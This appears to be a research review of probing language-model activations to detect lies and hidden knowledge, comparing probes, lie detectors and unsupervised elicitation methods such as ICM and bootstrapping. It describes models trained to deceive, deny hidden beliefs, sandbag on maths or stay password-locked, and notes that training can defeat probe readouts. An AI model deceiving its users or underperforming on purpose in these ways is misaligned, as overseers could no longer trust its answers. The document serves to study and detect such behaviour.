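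Schouten and colleagues measured the effect of their intervention only with the probe, whereas Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses their directions by measuring its output. Moving activations along Marks and Tegmark's directions made the model more likely to call false statements true. The difference-in-means direction, which requires labels, had the largest effect.

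## Whether activations reveal more than the model's answers

Reading activations is worth the effort only if it recovers something that the model's answers leave out. A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers may show only that the prompt was poor, because the same model can answer correctly under a different prompt. The cleanest tests use models that give wrong answers even though they demonstrably encode the right ones.

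### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Mallen and colleagues deliberately built such models by fine-tuning (further training) eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets. The 96 "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make errors that follow a rule for each task when it mentions Bob. When checking addition, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he accepts 37 + 15 = 62 and rejects 37 + 15 = 52. He judges a review by whether it contains any word from a list of positive words.

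In the main test, the researchers fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and applied them to the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers, and the model happens to be truthful on those. They measured the share of the performance gap that a probe recovered:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

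The floor, 0.53 on average, comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in his own prompts. The ceiling, 0.87, comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's. The results were:

| Probe on contrast pairs | Labels used in fitting | Share recovered | Share when fitted on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.75 | – |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.72 | – |
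| CCS | No | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Contrast-pair PCA | No | 0.54 | 0.36 |

A share of 0.75 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79, and 0.54 to about 0.71. So all four probes could often identify the right answer while the model was giving Bob's wrong one, and the probes trained with labels were clearly better. CCS and PCA still needed labels to choose their sign and layer.

The last column shows the most damaging result for unsupervised methods. Their supposed advantage is that they can learn from questions nobody can label, including Bob's hard ones, but adding those questions made both methods much worse. One possible reason is that the model's expected output matches the truth in Alice's prompts but differs from it in Bob's. When the prompts are mixed, "matches the expected output" becomes a competing feature that, like truth, changes sign within each pair. Prompt wording also affects the results.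 On Mistral 7B, using varied texts in a standard frame raised PCA's share from 0.35 to 0.67 in this setting.

The unsupervised probes, however, rarely followed Bob's errors, and their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's hard ones. Accuracy with Alice was a much poorer guide for labelled probes at late layers. Mallen and colleagues suggest building this tendency of the unsupervised probes into a labelled method.

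Most of the shortfall comes from transfer rather than missing information. When the researchers trained a probe directly on Bob's prompts with correct labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's prompts.

They also tried a detector that flags suspicious outputs without correcting them. It records the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, and measures how far the outputs on a new question depart from that pattern. Without seeing any of Bob's prompts in advance, it separated his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It did noticeably worse on the datasets where fine-tuning had barely changed the model's answers, which suggests that it partly detects the change in behaviour and not just the name "Bob".

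### Why erring on a keyword is easier to detect than concealment

A quirky model is trained to give Alice the right answers, so it has to keep them available. A researcher can therefore collect truthful examples in exactly the same format as the false ones. Someone auditing a model that conceals something may have no such examples, or only examples on subjects where the model conceals nothing.

The quirky models also aren't lying in the ordinary sense. Some prompts ask whether Bob thinks a city is a capital, and a model that gives Bob's opinion has answered correctly. Nothing in the training discourages activations that reveal the truth, either. Most models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which changes the weights only slightly. With full fine-tuning, the best probe's share fell from 0.76 to 0.69, although CCS did a little better.

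### Lie detectors and verified beliefs

If a developer trains a model to claim that the sky is green, the model might come to represent the sky as green, or it might learn to say the sentence by reflex. Either way, a lie detector would have no contradicting belief to find. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. This makes a detector's results on such models hard to interpret, whether it succeeds or fails.

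They therefore trained 13 models, each based on one of two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each model has a hidden belief or habit that it mentions in its written reasoning but denies in its answer. One kind treats the user as female. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. Another kind deliberately does badly on maths questions in English.

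To verify the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded every response whose reasoning didn't show the belief. They also checked whether the beliefs affected tasks unlike those in training. The models with a gender belief acted on it in 60% of such cases for one Qwen version and 78% for the other, and the maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This is better evidence of belief than most earlier test models offer, but the researchers acknowledge a circularity in the method. Showing that a model believes something it denies requires detecting the lie somehow, so the test can include only lies that are detectable in at least one way.

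For comparison, they prompted 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Three of the detectors learned from labelled examples of honest and lying responses:

- The "Apollo" probe, from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reads the activations of the response.
- The "Did-You-Lie" probe asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the activation at its yes or no.
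- The "unrelated questions" classifier asks 50 irrelevant yes-no questions and uses the probabilities of the answers, without activations.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The medians were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
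|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy fell drastically, but the AUROC results were slightly better, with both probes still ranking lies above honest responses about three quarters of the time. The researchers had set each cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary responses, which evidently worked badly for the trained models. The original Apollo work also had a problem with its cut-off. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues got 73.2% after correcting an error in the code that set the cut-off.

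The drop has causes other than fine-tuning. When the researchers prompted ordinary models to keep the gender secret, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already near chance, so both methods are probably unsuited to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe still reached 0.85, so fine-tuning is the more likely reason it failed on the fine-tuned models.

A language model that read the full response, including the reasoning, did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. Still, when a model openly writes out its reasoning, reading it is an obvious alternative to using a probe.

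Cooney and colleagues didn't test CCS or any other unsupervised probe, so their results are only indirect evidence about unsupervised methods. An unsupervised probe would also have to handle the change from prompted to trained lies, and it would have to find the right feature without labels. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might still be useful as one tool among several in an audit. All the detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable, but it is unknown whether this also holds for trained lies.

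### Recognising the right answer among decoys

A more encouraging result comes from Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, a study from September that borrows from criminal investigation. In a concealed information test, an examiner shows a suspect the real murder weapon among several decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the real one. Dingeto gives a model a question with its answer options and reads the activation at the last token of each. If $x_{q,c}$ is the activation for the correct option of question $q$ and $x_{q,j}$ are those for the $k-1$ wrong ones, the direction is

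$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q}\left(x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne c} x_{q,j}\right).$$

The option with the highest score along $w$ counts as the one that the model recognises.

The method that Dingeto describes as "reference-free" still requires questions labelled with their correct answers, although as few as ten were enough. A second version is close to unsupervised. It subtracts the average of each question's options and takes the top principal component of the result, much as contrast-pair PCA does with two answers, but labels were used to choose the component. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the resulting direction identified the right option 81.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the direction found with labels. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the figures were 88.9% and 89.8%.

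Eight models from five families were prompted to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The labelled direction recovered the right answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four options. On questions the models couldn't answer even when asked to answer honestly, it reached only 0.28 to 0.40. It also worked on a model trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a trigger (0.85), and on other researchers' "password-locked" model, which shows its abilities only when given the password (0.93). Training designed to remove hazardous knowledge reduced the accuracy from 0.85 to 0.39, about the level for questions the model had never been able to answer.

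This last comparison is perhaps the most useful part of the study, because a model can give the same wrong output whether it still represents the correct answer internally or has lost it, and the probe can help distinguish the two cases. Failing to find the knowledge with a probe doesn't prove that it is permanently gone, since light retraining can sometimes bring it back.

Dingeto also checked how much the activations added to what an observer could infer from outputs alone. The task was to separate concealed answers from genuine ignorance, and the AUROCs were:

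| Model | Activations | Outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to underperform without a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | – |
| Password-locked | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Trained to block hazardous topics | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The last two models had low confidence in their wrong answers, so their outputs already helped identify those answers as wrong. The activations helped most when a model confidently concealed an answer. However, a developer can train a model so that this readout fails.

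Dingeto's results look much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, but the two studies test different things. Dingeto looks for ordinary facts that the models learned long before any training to conceal anything, and fits the direction on the same kind of question. Cooney and colleagues look for a lie about something the model learned in fine-tuning, using detectors trained on lies about other subjects.

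Most of these answers are also available without a probe. Dingeto counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly when asked for an honest answer. If the concealment comes from a prompt, anyone who can remove the prompt can ask the model directly. The probe is useful when the user doesn't know which prompt, trigger or password would produce an honest answer.

### Choosing a fair answer to compare with

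The way a model is questioned has a surprisingly large effect on whether a probe appears more accurate than the model's own answers. For multiple-choice questions, the standard method is to take the option whose text the model rates most probable after the question. But that probability depends on the option's wording as well as its truth, so a correct answer in unusual words can lose to a wrong one in common words. Listing the options as A, B, C and D and having the model pick a letter avoids this problem.

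*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) compared a direction fitted on fifty labelled questions with a baseline that used the standard method with the average log-probability per token. On ARC, across five models, the baseline was right 35% to 48% of the time and the direction 45% to 80%. Some of the direction's advantage may come from the baseline's weakness rather than from hidden knowledge, and it is unclear how much would remain if the baseline were the model's lettered answer.

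The gain on TruthfulQA is harder to dismiss. In the five models Armstrong and colleagues tested, the direction raised accuracy from between 29% and 40% to between 72% and 81%. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, so it makes sense that the most probable text is often wrong. But most of the gain depended on the fifty labels coming from TruthfulQA. A direction fitted on ARC added only 5 to 13 points in the three models tested. The TruthfulQA labels may have helped locate knowledge that the models don't use when answering, or they may have fitted the direction to other features of correct answers in this dataset, such as a more cautious tone. Testing a classifier that uses only the wording of the answers would help distinguish these explanations.

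Using the direction to choose among a model's own answers also failed to improve accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues generated five answers to each TriviaQA question and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%.

Other studies in 2026 asked how much activations add to easily available information when the aim is to predict errors. All of these probes used labels:

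- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a predictor based on outputs. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, it rose by only 0.002 and 0.004, but the predictor was already close to perfect there.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared activations with simple features of the prompt, including a question's category. Activations improved predictions of correctness by three percentage points at most, which is within the noise, and made them worse for obscure subjects.
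- Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on a model's own activations and on those of other models reading the same questions. On the standard test, the model's own activations were no better at predicting whether it would answer correctly.

The last result is a reason for caution because, if another model's activations work equally well, the probe may have learned which questions are hard. That doesn't require a model to have private knowledge of its own errors.

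Activations may not reveal some errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and only indirectly whether its answer is true. Standard detectors failed on one kind of hallucination, whose activations largely overlapped with those of correct answers. Another kind was easy to detect because its activations formed a separate cluster. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, are more optimistic. They detected errors better than existing methods by reading activations at the tokens that contain the exact answer. But their probes transferred only between tasks that call on similar skills, so they doubt there is a universal truthfulness feature.

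### Labels from the model's own answers

The unsupervised methods described so far fit a direction to activations, but other methods without labels use only the model's outputs. The simplest is zero-shot prompting, where the score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". In tests by Burns and colleagues, CCS beat calibrated zero-shot prompting by only four points, though on one model it was less affected by a misleading prefix.

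Zero-shot prompting is a particularly weak way of questioning a base model, which has learned only to continue text. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, proposes a stronger way called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of labels that make sense together. If $D$ is a set of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, its score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{the other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

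The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. For 100 labels, the sum is −10.5 if the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, and −69.3 if the labels are arbitrary and each gets 0.5. The second term is there because labelling everything "true" can also make the labels very predictable.

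The algorithm starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks another example, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the existing labels, and fixes any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. It may also keep a change that lowers the score, but this becomes less likely the larger the drop and the longer the search has run. It can pick the same example more than once, which lets it correct earlier labels. The researchers then use the labelled examples in a prompt or to fine-tune the model.

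This largely avoids the sign ambiguity of CCS. The words "true" and "false" already mean something to the model, so it usually assigns the labels a lower probability when they are all reversed. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

Accuracies for Llama models fine-tuned on the different labels were as follows, with the best layer and sign of CCS for comparison:

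| Task | ICM (%) | Correct labels (%) | Human labels (%) | CCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 63.0 |
| More helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender from blog posts | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | – |

ICM came within about a point of correct labels on three tasks and beat human labels on Alpaca. Each human label on Alpaca was a single judgement, while the test answers came from a vote among four people, so the human labels were bound to contain errors. On the gender task, people were right only 60% of the time. Cases like this motivate unsupervised methods, since the model can do something that its supervisors can't.

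The comparison with CCS is less fair, because ICM's figures include fine-tuning and the CCS figures don't. More seriously, the TruthfulQA result isn't strictly unsupervised, because the consistency check forces two answers to a question to have the same label whenever their correct labels are the same. An obviously false answer can therefore reveal that several harder ones are false too.

Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained an assistant to get high scores. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. The reward model did worse on average than one trained on the same number of human labels.

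ICM can elicit only concepts that are salient to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues asked which of two poems was better and secretly defined "better" as mentioning the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. This result is unsurprising, but the same limit applies if a popular misconception is more salient than the truth.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) later used ICM to infer how different groups would answer opinion surveys. The inferred labels worked about as well as real ones, with 71.7% accuracy compared with 71.2% on one international survey. For some countries, though, ICM did not significantly improve on zero-shot prompting, and for Brazil it made the results worse. The success on surveys also shows why coherence isn't enough to identify truth, because a group's opinions can be coherent too.

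### A cheaper way to bootstrap

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of ICM mattered. Prompting with randomly labelled examples alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels can't teach the model the right answers, so these examples probably help by making the task and the answer format clear.

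Their best simple method, bootstrapping with consistency, works as follows:

1. Ask the model for zero-shot answers to some of the training questions.
2. Correct contradictions by keeping the answer in which the model is most confident.
3. Put eight of these answers into a prompt, half "true" and half "false", and use it to label another set of questions.
4. Correct contradictions again, and use 128 of the new answers as examples in the final prompt.

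This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. The model's answers improved from round to round even though it received no new facts, which means many of its zero-shot errors came from how it was prompted.

Bootstrapping also needs much less computation than ICM. Every step of ICM rechecks all the existing labels, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM took hours to label 256 examples, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it gave labels of similar accuracy with much less computation.

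Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's results with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the run finished. They had confirmed the settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar problems. The successful work on surveys supports ICM, but an unstable method is risky when nobody has correct labels to check whether it has collapsed.

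*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that ICM, bootstrapping and debate between copies of a model all optimise roughly the same quantity, the joint probability of the model's answers. This would explain why such different procedures do about equally well. According to the paper, they succeed when the model's prior is a good approximation of the facts. If so, none of them can correct an error that is consistent with the rest of that prior.

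Bootstrapping got its good results under easy conditions, where the data were roughly balanced, the questions had definite answers and no feature was more salient than truth. In harder tests by Canavan and colleagues, no method was reliable, including bootstrapping. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about ten points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. They also see no strong reason to expect these techniques to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful models.

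### When a probe is worth the trouble

For ordinary questions where there is no reason to expect the model to mislead, improving the prompt is the first thing to try, and it may be enough. The prompt can list the options with letters or include examples, which can be the model's own earlier answers if no labels exist. To show that activations reveal more than the model's answers, a probe must outperform this kind of prompting, not just the zero-shot probability of an answer's text.

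The case for probes is stronger when a model represents a quantity internally but states it inaccurately. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear probes on activations to estimate economic statistics, using a few dozen labelled examples. The probes' estimates were often more accurate than the model's text output, especially for less common statistics. This held for models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. These probes were supervised, and a few dozen known values are easy to find for most published statistics.

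The other good case is suspected concealment, where better prompting may only produce a more convincing false answer. Methods such as ICM and bootstrapping are unlikely to help because they build on the model's own answers, and their developers tested them on models that weren't trained to hide anything. Dingeto's results suggest that a probe can help if the model learned the facts before it learned to conceal them, but results from Cooney and colleagues suggest that probes can't yet be trusted on a secret the model acquired later. If even ten questions with known answers are available, a direction fitted to those answers is the natural choice, with an unsupervised direction as a check.

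A probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose both are right on 80% of yes-no questions and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of the questions, and on those they are right 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question and are right only 80% of the time. Measuring how often both are wrong on the same question, using questions with known answers, is therefore more informative than comparing their accuracies.
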